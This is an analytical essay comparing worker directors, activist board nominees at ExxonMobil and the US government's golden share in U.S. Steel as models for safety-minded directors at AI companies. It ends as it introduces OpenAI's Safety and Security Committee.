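In a summary of their German study, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining suggest that worker directors have a reason to be moderate, because they are in the minority and can win only by persuading some of the shareholders' side. The Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* adds that they often defer to shareholder directors because workers benefit when the company does well. A safety director who needs other directors' votes might also become moderate. That could make them more persuasive, but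 outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were negotiating skillfully or had stopped objecting.

Another explanation is that European managers already listen to their staff. In a 2013 survey, just under half of managers at workplaces without formal representation said workers had been directly involved in the most important recent decision. Where workers had formal representatives, 60% of managers said the representatives had been involved. So the law may add little, although managers may have meant different things by "involved".

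The evidence gives less support to another explanation the review considers, that strong unions, industry-wide wage agreements and labor laws leave worker directors with little to do. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found no larger wage effects in German industries where fewer workers had such agreements. Jäger and Schoefer (2026) also report that a recent study of France, where relations between unions and employers are much more hostile, found results similar to those from Germany and Finland. The French result is evidence against explaining the small effects by friendly labor relations alone, and it makes worker directors' lack of authority look more important.

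Managers' attitudes are consistent with this. According to the review, 71% of German executives opposed abolishing the one-third rule, and 76% of Swedish company directors viewed worker directors positively. Companies also don't appear to keep their staff numbers just below the legal thresholds to avoid having worker directors. Executives might like worker directors because they are useful or because they seldom get in the way. German executives were less positive about boards on which workers held half the seats.

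### Risk, debt and safety at work

How much risk a company takes would be a closer comparison than wages to the choices that matter at an AI company, but the evidence on it is thin. In the 2019 version of the German study, companies with worker directors borrowed about as much relative to their assets as others. They paid slightly less interest on their debt, which might mean that lenders considered them safer, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Jäger and colleagues mention that workers may prefer safer projects, or that the companies had more assets to offer as collateral.

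Workers have a reason to be cautious, since a shareholder can spread money over many companies but an employee usually has one job. In a study by Han Kim, Ernst Maug and Christoph Schneider, cited in the review, employees of German companies where workers held half the board seats had better protection from layoffs and accepted slightly lower wages in return. This suggests worker directors can change how a company distributes risk when they hold half the seats and the employees who elect them care about the outcome.

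The best evidence on physical safety is from Finland, where Harju and colleagues estimated that worker representation had an effect of almost exactly zero on sickness absence. Sickness absence is a crude measure, because it counts flu as well as accidents. The new representatives also had little left to add, since by 2009 practically every Finnish workplace with more than 150 employees had a separate health and safety representative. Evidence on such outcomes is sparse, according to the review, and doesn't rule out that worker directors can make a workplace safer.

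Even good evidence on workplace accidents would only partly apply to AI. Workers who might be injured have a reason to speak up, but worker directors may side with management if the danger falls on strangers and everyone's wages depend on the risky product. At OpenAI in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless the board that had fired Altman resigned. A director elected by those employees would have found it hard to oppose them.

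### Volkswagen's emissions fraud

Volkswagen is the obvious case to examine for what happens when the harm falls on outsiders. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen soon admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

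Volkswagen's supervisory board had twenty members when the diesel emissions scandal broke in 2015. Workers and their union held ten seats, and the state of Lower Saxony, which owned a fifth of the voting shares, appointed two more. Together these twelve could outvote the Porsche and Piëch families and the other shareholders. A special law also required two-thirds of the board to approve building or moving a factory, so the worker directors could block the decisions their voters cared about most. The acting chair at the time was Berthold Huber, a former head of the metalworkers' union.

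The worker and state directors say they knew nothing about the fraud. Olaf Lies, one of the state's two directors, told the BBC that the board had learned of the problems at its last meeting, shortly before the media did. Volkswagen staff had admitted to US regulators on September 3 that the software existed, about two weeks before the public announcement. Chief executive Martin Winterkorn had received a memo about the American emissions problem in May 2014, though the company said it wasn't clear that he had read it.

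Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the board until April 2015, gave a different account. According to German press reports in 2017, he told investigators that he had heard of possible cheating early in 2015, asked Winterkorn about it and been reassured. He said he had then told the board's inner committee, whose members included Huber, the works council leader Bernd Osterloh and the state's premier, Stephan Weil. They all denied being told, and Volkswagen said its lawyers had found nothing to support the claim. Piëch had a motive to embarrass them, because the committee had helped to force him out.

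In April 2015 Piëch tried to remove Winterkorn. The committee reportedly backed Winterkorn by five votes to one, with the worker and state members in the majority, and Piëch resigned. So these directors had power over who ran the company, and they used it to keep the chief executive under whom the fraud had continued. On the public evidence, the dispute wasn't about emissions, and they may have had good reasons for their choice.

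The criticism that codetermination weakened oversight rests mainly on incentives. Worker directors and the politicians who represented Lower Saxony both wanted to keep jobs in German factories, so managers who protected those jobs could expect support and perhaps fewer awkward questions. Volkswagen also had a history of courting its worker representatives. In 2007 a German court convicted its former personnel chief, Peter Hartz, over illegal payments to the head of the works council, who also sat on the supervisory board. Weil was close enough to the company that his office asked it to check a draft of his 2015 speech to the state parliament about the scandal.

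Defenders of codetermination can reply that no board could have caught Volkswagen's diesel emissions fraud, because the company's own engineers were hiding it. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 to conspiracy and obstructing justice, and some employees had destroyed documents. The shareholders' directors, who had billions at stake, didn't uncover the fraud either. This kind of cheating clearly can happen without codetermination, since Fiat Chrysler's parent company had no worker directors, yet its American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2022 to a conspiracy over diesel emissions.

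The reply is convincing for the years when only a small group of engineers and managers knew, but weaker for the last sixteen months. In May 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published road tests in which two of three diesel cars far exceeded the American emissions limits. They didn't name the makers, but both cars were Volkswagens. That December the company recalled about half a million vehicles in the United States to fix their emissions. A director could have asked why the recall was necessary and who had checked that the repair worked. The answer might have been another lie, as Piëch's account suggests, unless the board had paid for its own tests.

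Codetermination probably didn't cause the fraud, but it offered no visible protection against it. Twelve stakeholder directors had the votes to order an investigation, and ten of them came from the workforce or its union, where somebody knew about the fraud. Yet no engineer is known to have warned them. An engineer who did would have been asking directors elected to protect jobs to expose a problem that threatened thousands of jobs. A director chosen for concern about public safety would have been a more natural person to call, but would still have needed a way to check what managers said. University researchers with no board seat exposed the discrepancy by testing a few cars with portable measuring equipment.

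## Engine No. 1's directors at ExxonMobil, and activist nominees in general

An activist nominee is the candidate of a shareholder who campaigns to change the company's course. Unlike German worker directors, whose seats the law guarantees, activist nominees have to win an election, usually while management campaigns for someone else. In May 2021 a new investment fund called Engine No. 1 won three of the twelve seats on the board of ExxonMobil, the largest American oil company, after arguing that Exxon was unprepared for a world that burns less oil. Like a safety director at an AI company, its nominees joined the board of a business whose main product can harm people who have no vote in the company.

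### How a tiny shareholder won three seats

Engine No. 1 owned about 0.02% of Exxon's shares when it announced in December 2020 that it would nominate four directors. Van Wert (2021), in *The Campaign to Reenergize ExxonMobil*, lists the campaign's goals as new directors, stricter control of capital spending, a plan for the shift to clean energy, and executive pay more closely aligned with shareholders' interests. The list didn't include a cut in oil output, though tighter spending controls would probably have meant fewer new oil fields.

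Exxon was a vulnerable target. Henisz (2023) reports in *Engine No. 1* that its shares had returned 28% over the decade before the pandemic, compared with 85% for its average competitor. None of Exxon's independent directors had worked in the energy industry. Engine No. 1's founder, Chris James, could therefore appeal to investors who cared only about returns.

Exxon responded by adding three directors of its own choosing before the vote. This satisfied D.E. Shaw, a much larger hedge fund that had also been pressing for change, and Exxon used that agreement to push Engine No. 1 to give up, according to Shareholder Forum's *How Exxon Lost a Board Battle With a Small Hedge* (2021). But large public pension funds in California and New York backed Engine No. 1's campaign. It also had partial support from BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three biggest managers of index funds, which buy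 every company in a stock index. The three managers held about 21% of Exxon's shares and cast close to 30% of the votes.

| Engine No. 1's nominee | Background | Votes (millions) | Index fund managers in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaisa Hietala | Renewable fuels executive | 1,511 | BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street |
| Gregory Goff | Oil executive | 1,426 | BlackRock, Vanguard |
| Alexander Karsner | Former US assistant energy secretary | 1,218 | BlackRock, State Street |
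| Anders Runevad (lost) | Former wind-turbine executive | 295 | None |

Karsner beat the most popular losing candidate, an Exxon nominee who got 1,145 million votes, by about 73 million. Engine No. 1's entire holding was roughly 1% of that margin. *Was the Exxon Fight a Bellwether?* (Ball, Miller and Westcott, 2021) reports that BlackRock held 283 million shares. If BlackRock had withheld them, Karsner would have lost and Goff would have taken the last of the twelve seats. Vanguard, which held 349 million, could have kept Goff off the board on its own.

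These managers had rarely opposed a company over the environment. In 2019 BlackRock and Vanguard supported fewer than one in ten environmental and social proposals. Charlie Penner, who ran the campaign, argued that energy companies made up only about 3% of the S&P 500, so index investors should worry about what climate change would do to the other 97%. A similar argument could apply to an index fund that owns shares in an AI company and in other companies that an AI disaster might damage.

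BlackRock and Vanguard published more conventional explanations, citing Exxon's long-run performance and the board's lack of energy experience. Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, thought Engine No. 1's central argument was about operating performance. At the same meeting, a proposal for a report on climate lobbying won 64% of the votes, while one for a "greenwashing audit" won about 5%. The nominees had a mandate to improve Exxon's planning but hardly any mandate to shrink its main business.

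### What changed at Exxon, and when

The new directors had one vote each and no consent rights, so they needed four of the other nine directors for a majority. Jeffrey Ubben, an investor who had joined the board that March, was a likely ally, and BlackRock mentioned him alongside them when it explained its vote. The new directors could see internal plans that Engine No. 1 could not. Exxon doesn't publish its board minutes, so the evidence of their influence comes mainly from the order of events and from what other oil companies did.

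Exxon made its biggest spending cuts before the campaign began. In November 2020, after the pandemic pushed down oil prices, it reduced planned capital spending by $10 billion a year and announced 14,000 layoffs. Chevron also cut its spending plans the following month. Darren Woods, Exxon's chief executive, had wanted to produce another million barrels a day by 2025, but by March 2021 the company expected output to stay roughly flat.

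The nominees more plausibly deserve some credit for Exxon's spending restraint after oil prices recovered. Oil averaged about $100 a barrel in 2022 and Exxon earned $56 billion, yet it kept that year's capital spending within the range it had set when prices were low. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2021 that directors, including some of the new ones, had questioned large gas projects in Mozambique and Vietnam. That report is the closest there is to direct evidence that the nominees challenged particular investments. But investors were demanding restraint from the whole industry, and Exxon was moving ahead with the Mozambique project again by late 2025.

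Exxon's emissions pledges changed more visibly. According to Penner, Woods had regarded emissions targets as a "beauty competition". In December 2020, a week after Engine No. 1 announced its campaign, Exxon promised to cut the emissions from producing each barrel. In January 2022, eight months after the vote, it set a goal of net-zero emissions by 2050 from the operations it controls. The goal excludes emissions from the fuel that customers burn, which make up most of the total. BP and Shell had announced broader goals in 2020, and Chevron had set a net-zero aim for its own oil and gas production in October 2021. The new directors may have hastened Exxon's pledge, but Exxon was already one of the last big oil companies without one. Oil prices explain little of the change in pledges, since a distant goal cost almost nothing at first.

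The new directors' most plausible effect was on Exxon's spending on low-carbon technology. During the campaign, Exxon created a low-carbon business and planned to spend $3 billion on it through 2025. Six months after the vote, it planned to spend $15 billion over six years, about four times as much per year, and by December 2024 it planned to spend up to $30 billion from 2025 to 2030. But Chevron had also tripled its low-carbon budget in September 2021, and high oil profits made such plans easier to afford. In 2022, Congress also raised the tax credit for capturing carbon dioxide, a technology Exxon had already chosen.

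In December 2025 Exxon cut its low-carbon plan to about $20 billion, shortly after pausing a large hydrogen plant in Texas that had too few customers. Hietala and Karsner were still directors in October 2025, but City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System's *Class Action Complaint* (2025) does not list Goff as a director. Changes in government support and demand explain the rise and fall in spending at least as well as the nominees' presence does.

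Meanwhile, Exxon's oil business grew. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a Texas shale oil producer, for about $60 billion in shares. Both boards approved the deal unanimously, so Engine No. 1's nominees supported the largest expansion of Exxon's oil production in decades. Less than two weeks later, Chevron agreed to buy another oil producer, Hess, for $53 billion. Two years of high prices had left Exxon and Chevron with plenty of cash.

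The Pioneer purchase may have been consistent with what the nominees stood for. Engine No. 1 had complained that Exxon was investing in oil that would be profitable only above $87 a barrel, compared with $47 to $60 for its competitors. Pioneer's oil was much cheaper to produce and would still be profitable if demand fell. But oil that is cheaper to produce is no better for the climate. Exxon produced about 4.7 million barrels a day of oil and gas in 2025, a million more than in 2021, and planned to reach 5.5 million by 2030. BP had promised in 2020 to cut its output by 40%, but abandoned that aim in February 2025.

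In January 2024 Exxon sued two of its own shareholders, Arjuna Capital and Follow This, over their proposal that it cut emissions faster. Neither prices nor competitors explain the lawsuit. Companies that want to leave a proposal off the ballot normally ask the US securities regulator for permission. The investors withdrew theirs within two weeks, but Exxon kept the case going until June, when a judge dismissed it because Arjuna had promised not to file such proposals again. Majority Action (2024), a campaign group, argued that Exxon was trying to intimidate shareholders who worried about climate risk.

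None of the three directors is known to have criticized the suit in public, even though they owed their seats to a shareholder campaign. If they objected privately, they failed to stop it. Majority Action urged shareholders to vote against the entire board that May, and CalPERS, the Californian pension fund that had backed all four of Engine No. 1's nominees in 2021, did so. But according to PRI's *Board member vote at ExxonMobil*, Goff, Hietala and Karsner each won between 95% and 97% of the vote, compared with 91.6% for Woods.

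### Better management or better credibility

Engine No. 1's supporters can fairly say that Exxon did much of what the fund had asked for. It spent more carefully, set targets it had once dismissed and put several times as much money into low-carbon technology. Its share price roughly doubled between the vote and the end of 2025. (So did Shell's, without a proxy fight.)

Critics can reply that Exxon kept its strategy and gained a more respectable board to defend it. ExxonMobil's *2026 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2026) reports that all twelve board candidates were elected that May, with average support of about 97.7%. The company told shareholders that the current environment "does not change our strategy; it proves its effectiveness". Some of this support may have come because the new directors made the board more credible to investors who had wanted energy experts on it. But record oil production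 and large payouts would have pleased most shareholders under the old board too.

The critics seem to be right about oil. The nominees didn't stop output from growing, and there is no sign that they tried. Supporters have a stronger case on low-carbon spending and on how carefully ExxonMobil chose its projects, but even there the nominees' contribution is hard to identify. ExxonMobil had announced low-carbon projects and cost cuts before any of the three took a seat, and it said on the day of the vote that shareholders had responded well to those announcements.

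### What activist nominees change at other companies

Exxon is a single case, but researchers have studied thousands of activist campaigns. Most of these campaigns came from hedge funds that wanted higher returns, so the research findings mainly concern what a minority can do when it asks for something other shareholders also want.

Ian Gow, Sa-Pyung Sean Shin and Suraj Srinivasan examined 3,259 campaigns at US companies from 2004 to 2016, which put 1,623 activist directors on boards. About 40% of these directors worked for the hedge fund behind the campaign. Their summary, *The Determinants and Consequences of Appointing Activist Directors* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), links the directors' arrival to more sales of businesses, fewer acquisitions, higher payouts to shareholders, more debt, more changes of chief executive, and less spending on equipment and research. When the director was a fund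 employee, payouts were higher by nearly 15% of the company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization.

Return on assets rose by 1.8 percentage points over five years after an activist director joined. Share prices rose by about 1% around the appointment, so investors apparently expected the director to be useful.

Most activists who win board seats get them by negotiation. *Dancing With Activists* (Bebchuk, Brav and colleagues, 2019) followed 3,012 hedge fund campaigns that began between 2000 and 2013. Only 137 reached a contested vote, while 399 ended in a settlement. A typical settlement added one or two directors to a board of eight or nine. About 86% of settlements changed the board, but only 8% required a specific action such as selling the company or replacing its chief executive.

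A settlement with an activist can lead to changes it doesn't mention. In 2014 the auction house Sotheby's gave three board seats to the hedge fund Third Point, which had demanded the chief executive's removal. The agreement left him in place, but six months later Sotheby's announced his departure "by mutual agreement", and its lead independent director praised his dedication. Bebchuk and colleagues suggest that activists accept settlements that don't spell out such changes because this lets managers save face, and because the new directors can first learn things that outsiders don't know.

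One study compared companies that had settled with activist investors with similar companies in the same industries that no activist had targeted. About 12% of the settling companies changed their chief executive each year before the settlement, and 28% did in the year after it, against 11% of the similar companies. Dividends and share buybacks had averaged around 4% of the settling companies' market value, and rose by 1.1 to 1.2 percentage points in the year of the settlement.

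The evidence that settlements lead to a sale of the whole company is weaker. In the year of a settlement, a company was 6.7 percentage points more likely to be sold than a similar company. After Bebchuk and colleagues allowed for the effect of the campaign itself, the difference fell to 2.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. Unlike Gow, Shin and Srinivasan, they found little lasting improvement in return on assets after settlements, though they did find some after contested votes.

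Large changes can therefore follow when activists win a minority of one or two board seats, whereas worker directors seem to achieve much less. But activists choose their targets, and a fund may ask for seats at a company whose chief executive was already in trouble. Comparing that company with others of similar size and performance only partly corrects for this.

Many shareholders already want a company to pay out cash or sell a weak division, so an activist director seeking those changes mostly has to overcome managers' reluctance. A safety director who wants to delay a profitable AI model is asking shareholders to give up some profit. The drop in research spending suggests that an ordinary activist might cut safety work that brings in no revenue.

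### The threat of another vote

Directors who serve alongside an activist nominee know that shareholders may soon replace more of them. *Consequences to Directors of Shareholder Activism* (Gow, Shin and Srinivasan, 2016) found that directors of targeted companies were almost twice as likely to leave their boards. The other directors therefore have a personal reason to listen, whatever they think of the new member's arguments.

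Companies sometimes change even when activists don't win a board seat. Bebchuk and colleagues found that chief executives also left more often after campaigns that produced neither a settlement nor a vote. At Exxon, BlackRock voted against two directors in 2020 because of slow progress on climate reporting. Both kept their seats, but Hiller and Kerber reported before the 2021 contest that the company had since released more emissions data. Exxon also made its pledge to cut emissions per barrel and created its low-carbon business while it was trying to avoid losing a board election.

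Other results suggest that the seat adds something. Payouts rose after settlements but not detectably after campaigns in general. Gow, Shin and Srinivasan found that activists who wanted higher payouts or the sale of a business were more likely to succeed if they also had a director on the board. Angie Low and her coauthors found that companies gained more value when activists placed independent directors on the board than when they campaigned without doing so. The gain was larger when the activist who had nominated the director remained a shareholder, which is what one would expect if the seat works better with a threat behind it. (An activist might also stay longer at a company that is doing well.)

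These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of a seat from the effect of the activist's threat, because the activists with the most credible threats are also the most likely to get seats. Bebchuk and colleagues found that settlements were more common when the activist owned a large stake and had won earlier campaigns. A seat may sometimes mainly reflect the pressure managers were already under.

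A threat can also fade while the director stays on the board. Engine No. 1's nominees faced election every year, but after 2021 they ran as Exxon's own candidates, so they depended on the board to renominate them. In 2025 Exxon began offering individual investors a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends. Individual investors had held about 47% of its shares at the time of the contest. They can exclude contested elections from the instruction, but critics in PRI's *Board-Aligned Automatic Voting at Exxon Mobil Corporation* warn that the program could entrench the board, and the City of Hollywood Police Officers' Retirement System sued the directors over it. If many investors sign up without that exclusion, a fund like Engine No. 1 would need even more support from the big institutions.

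Founders who control a company may face no threat of losing a board election. Suppose they own 15% of the shares, and each of their shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one. For every 100 shares, the founders have 150 votes and the other shareholders have 85, so the founders hold 64% of the votes and can defeat a candidate whom every other shareholder supports. In the study by Bebchuk and colleagues, having more than one class of shares cut the odds that a campaign would end in a settlement by 54%.

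This makes the activist studies a poor guide to what one safety-minded director could achieve at a company such as Alphabet, Google's parent, whose founders control the vote through shares that carry ten votes each. A director there could make the same argument about long-term risk that Engine No. 1 made, and BlackRock and Vanguard might agree, but they wouldn't have enough votes to replace directors who ignored it. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, so a threat to replace them would have to come mainly from the trustees.

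## The US government's golden share in U.S. Steel: a seat compared with a veto

The other directors can always outvote an activist nominee, and the threat of another election may fade. The US government obtained stronger powers in June 2025, when it required both a board seat and a veto over a list of decisions as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel for about $14 billion. Three months later, U.S. Steel withdrew a plan to stop work at one of its plants after the government objected. The government's board seat was empty at the time, which makes it unusually easy to separate the effect of the veto from that of the seat.

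### What the golden share grants

A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over certain company decisions. Governments have typically kept one when selling a state-owned company to private investors. Mondaq cites Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales, both defense companies, and notes that such shares are rare in the United States.

President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's takeover of U.S. Steel in January 2025, after CFIUS, the committee of agencies that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, couldn't agree on what to do. Trump had also campaigned against the deal, but he approved it in June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The agreement is confidential, but some of its terms have been published. They include a promise by Nippon to invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel, which Nippon says it will do by 2028.

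The golden share is a single share of preferred stock, called Class G for "gold". The government can't sell it and earns nothing from it, according to a memo by the law firm Cravath. It lets the government appoint and remove one independent director. The company also needs the government's consent for the decisions listed in its charter. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* (2025) reproduces the charter as filed that June.

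| Decision that needs the government's consent | Limits |
|---|---|
| Closing, idling or selling Granite City Works | Until June 18, 2027; temporary idling and emergencies exempt |
| Closing, idling or selling any other production site | Until June 18, 2035; same exemptions |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying the promised investment | Depends on the company getting permits quickly |
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad | None |
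| Cutting employees' base salaries | Until June 18, 2030 |
| Selling steel at an average spot price below 85% of a market index | Measured over six months |
| Making a material purchase of a US business that competes with U.S. Steel or its suppliers | None |
| Making material changes to where it gets raw materials and steel | Changes meant to benefit the company or its customers exempt |
| Taking direct financial help from the Japanese government | Commercial loans and research in Japan exempt |
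| Failing to follow official recommendations on trade actions | None |
| Amending the charter | Changes foreseen in the security agreement exempt |

Anything the company does without the required consent is legally void. The company also can't remove the consent right by amending its charter, because the amendment would itself need consent. Anthropic's trustees have no such protection for their say over some risk reports.

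The golden share's wording also lets the government make U.S. Steel act, which a consent right normally can't do. The company needs permission to "reduce, waive or delay" its promised investment, so in practice it has to invest. It also needs permission to ignore a recommendation on trade actions, so the recommendation is close to an order. A consent right at an AI company could work the same way if it covered any decision to skip or shorten a promised safety test.

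Under the filing quoted by Spotlight PA (2025), the right to consent belongs to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. The next president gets no personal right, although the White House said that the share was "not granted to Trump specifically, but to whoever the president is".

### Granite City, September 2025

Granite City Works is a steel mill in southern Illinois. Its blast furnaces were already idle in September 2025, so it depended on steel slabs made elsewhere. Early that month, U.S. Steel said it would stop processing slabs there. *Trump is already wielding his 'golden share' authority at U.S. Steel* (Paoli, 2025) summarizes Wall Street Journal reporting that the company notified about 800 workers but planned to keep paying them.

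Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the chief executive, David Burritt, to object. *Did President Trump Intervene to Keep Granite City Works Open?*, an article on the local news site Granite City Gossip, reports that Lutnick also publicly dismissed the idea of closing a plant as "nonsense" and said that Trump had "enforced it". On September 19, the day before a planned rally, the company announced that it would keep supplying slabs. It told The Japan Times (2025) and other outlets that it had wanted to "maintain flexibility" and was "pleased to have found a solution", but didn't say what the solution was.

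No government director played a part in this, because the government's board seat was still empty. When the company named its new board in July, it was waiting for Trump to fill the Class G seat, according to TribLive. He filled it on November 20, two months after the company had backed down.

The government blocked the plan by threatening to use its veto. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, describes the government as exercising the veto. But Transport Topics (2025) reported that the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". No public document shows that the company asked for consent or that Trump formally refused it.

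Nobody therefore tested whether the veto covered this plan. The charter exempts temporary idling, and a company that kept paying its workers might have argued that it was only pausing the plant. A court might have disagreed, and U.S. Steel evidently preferred not to take that risk three months after completing a takeover that had taken a year and a half.

### How much was the veto and how much was other pressure?

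The government had other ways to hurt U.S. Steel. Trump's order of June 2025, published by the White House, prohibits the takeover unless the companies sign the security agreement and "remain in compliance thereafter", so a serious breach could have put Nippon's ownership at risk. The president also sets tariffs on imported steel, which affect the price of nearly everything U.S. Steel makes. Given these risks, U.S. Steel might have given way to an angry phone call from the commerce secretary even if there had been nothing in its charter about Granite City.

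Others also claimed some credit. Nikki Budzinski, a local Democratic congresswoman, said the company had reversed its decision "after we put the pressure on". The United Steelworkers union said it had pushed back and reminded political leaders of Nippon's commitments. The government thus had allies with their own reasons to protest publicly, while a director arguing in a confidential meeting usually lacks such allies.

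The written right probably still mattered. It named the plant and gave a date, so Lutnick could point to a specific promise instead of complaining generally about jobs. It also let a president who had approved the takeover hold the company to its terms without threatening to undo it. Most likely, the consent right gave the government a clear demand, and its wider leverage made the demand hard to refuse. One case can't show how well either would have worked alone.

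Giving way also cost U.S. Steel fairly little. The company had planned to keep paying the workers, so its only extra cost was for processing slabs at Granite City instead of elsewhere until June 2027, when it can close the plant without the government's consent. An AI company that holds back its best model for six months might lose far more and would have a much stronger reason to contest a veto. The Harvard Law Review article describes the government's rights as enforceable, but it also cites Sarah Bauerle Danzman of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, who thinks the government's enforcement options are "relatively weak".

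Later events make it harder to judge what would have happened without the veto. In December 2025 the company began restarting one of the Granite City furnaces, and in March 2026 it said the furnace was making steel again and that it had hired about 400 people to support it. U.S. Steel's *U. S. Steel to Restart Granite City’s Blast Furnace B* (2025) attributes the decision to customer demand and ordinary business planning. Burritt has also said that the golden share protected the plant, according to another Granite City Gossip report. These explanations could both be true, but if demand was already recovering, the company might have resumed work at the plant within months anyway, and the veto would have prevented a pause rather than a closure.

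### What the director is known to have done

Trump chose David Shapiro, chief counsel of the Commerce Department's Investment Accelerator, for the seat. Nothing is publicly known about what Shapiro has done as a director, which is normal for a private company's board. Trump gave the veto to a different official, William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*). Both men keep their roles only while they work for the government, and Trump can replace them sooner, so Shapiro is hardly independent of the president, though he may be independent of Nippon.

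The seat carries very little voting power. The board that the company announced in July 2025 had seven members: Burritt, three Nippon executives and three independent Americans (AIST, a steel industry association, *U. S. Steel Announces its Board of Directors*, 2025). If all seven are still there, Shapiro makes eight, and a proposal needs five votes. Suppose Burritt and the Nippon executives favor a plant closure and Shapiro opposes it. They need only one more vote from the three independent directors, whom Nippon chose. Shapiro's vote would therefore stop the closure only if all three opposed it too, whereas Kimmitt can stop it alone.

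A better argument for the seat is that it would give the government information. A veto is useful only if its holder hears about a decision in time. The company has to ask permission for a clear case, such as selling a mill, but the government might not hear about a plan that managers decide isn't on the list of actions requiring consent. A director who reads the board papers could notice that a planned "optimization" looks a lot like idling a plant and raise the alarm before 800 workers get a notice. The director would still have to see the plan before managers had settled it.

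In the one dispute that has become public, the veto mattered more than the board seat. David Plotinsky, a former official, had expected the seat to matter more. He told S&P Global that he gathered the share would "just be the hook to get the director".

### Later uses of the share

The government appears to have used the golden share to stop a decision only once, at Granite City, although a veto can also deter a company from proposing a plan at all. In June 2026 U.S. Steel announced a large upgrade of its Mon Valley Works, near Pittsburgh, as part of the $11 billion commitment. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the investment will preserve roughly 3,000 jobs there. The company would need the government's consent to cut or delay this spending, but the investment might have happened without the veto, since Nippon had offered to invest while seeking approval for the takeover and may want a modern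 mill anyway.

The share has also affected steelworkers, who have no rights under it. In the summer of 2026 the United Steelworkers were negotiating new contracts with U.S. Steel and its competitor Cleveland-Cliffs, where the union represents more than 20,000 workers combined. The union had opposed the golden share, but Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, said in Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) that the share gave it leverage over "terms and conditions that are hard to bargain over". Workers don't have to trade away wages for a promise not to move their jobs overseas if the president can already block the move. They might win similar promises from Cleveland-Cliffs, because the two companies usually settle on similar terms.

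The workers didn't write the list of decisions that the golden share lets the government veto, and the list doesn't cover what the union feared most, which was that Nippon would move work to non-union plants inside the United States.

### Directors with authority over one subject

US authorities have long used a different arrangement at foreign-owned companies that do secret defense work. The Defense Department can require such a company to appoint outside directors approved by the department. They must be US citizens with security clearances and no earlier ties to the foreign owner. These directors and executives with clearances form a security committee that oversees how the company protects classified information and sensitive technology. BAE Systems' American subsidiary operates under such an agreement. In the strictest version, the foreign owner gives up nearly all its voting rights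 to government-approved directors.

CFIUS also required a single director responsible for security when the Japanese company SoftBank took control of the phone company Sprint in 2013. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the most senior US military officer, took the post.

These directors both sit inside the company and have real authority over a defined subject, two things that the government split between Shapiro and Kimmitt. Their authority resembles that of the members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but on other subjects they are ordinary directors. The narrow subject makes the arrangement easier for an owner to accept. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell how often such directors have overruled anyone.

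Defense contractors also have an unusually good reason to cooperate, because a company that mishandles secrets can lose its clearance, and with it the contracts that made it worth buying. Few AI companies depend so heavily on one customer who cares about safety, so a similar committee at an AI company without such contracts would probably be weaker.

### What a veto can cost

The charter sets no standard that the president must meet before refusing consent, so the veto can block good decisions as well as bad ones. A president could also hold up a sensible plant sale until the company did an unrelated favor, and the company would have little recourse. No public evidence shows that this has happened at U.S. Steel, but a quiet trade of this kind would leave little evidence.

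Mike Masnick of Techdirt argues the arrangement was political from the start. If it were about security, he writes, control would always have rested with agencies that have expertise and continuity, whoever was president. He also quotes the trade expert Scott Lincicome, who says the US military needs very little domestic steel and buys none from U.S. Steel. The price rule lends Masnick's argument some support. If the market index averages $800 a ton over six months, U.S. Steel needs permission to sell at an average below $680. That protects competing steelmakers from a price war, but it is hard to see how it protects the country, and customers would have preferred the lower prices.

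The Harvard Law Review article defends the golden share, noting that the companies agreed to it and that earlier security agreements contained many of the same terms. It also argues that a veto is more flexible than a fixed ban. If conditions change, the company can ask for permission and explain why, whereas a ban would apply even when it no longer made sense. This is a fair point, and it would matter even more in AI, where a rule about a particular test can be out of date within a year. But the flexibility comes from the president's freedom to say yes or no, which is what worries Masnick.

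Narrower wording would make the veto harder to abuse but easier to avoid. A veto over "unsafe" releases could cover almost anything its holder disliked. A veto over releasing a model that had failed a named test would be much harder to misuse, but managers could choose a different test or release the model under another description. The exemption for temporary idling created a similar loophole at Granite City.

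A veto may also put off investors. Lawyers quoted in The Sun (Malaysia) warned that the golden share could scare foreign buyers away from American companies, and even the Harvard Law Review article accepts that it might deter takeovers that pose little risk. Nippon, which had offered 40% more than the market price before anyone mentioned a golden share, still went ahead, but other buyers might not. Nobody has yet measured the effect, which would be hard because buyers who are put off don't usually announce it.

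The drawbacks inside the company are easier to see. Portside reports that U.S. Steel now has less freedom to change its investment plans if the economy turns, which could make it more reluctant to agree to higher wages and health benefits for the workers whose jobs the share protects. Velazquez called the share a "wild card" for workers under a president who isn't consistently pro-union, because he saved Granite City in 2025 but could consent to closing another mill whenever he liked.

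## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee that can halt releases, and Paul Christiano's seat

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a golden share is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of the nonprofit that controls the company. Its members, a handful of part-time directors, can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Paul Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, joined the committee in September 2026. The other members can outvote him, so his appointment may show whether a minority seat matters more on a committee that can block a release.

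### Two boards with nearly the same members

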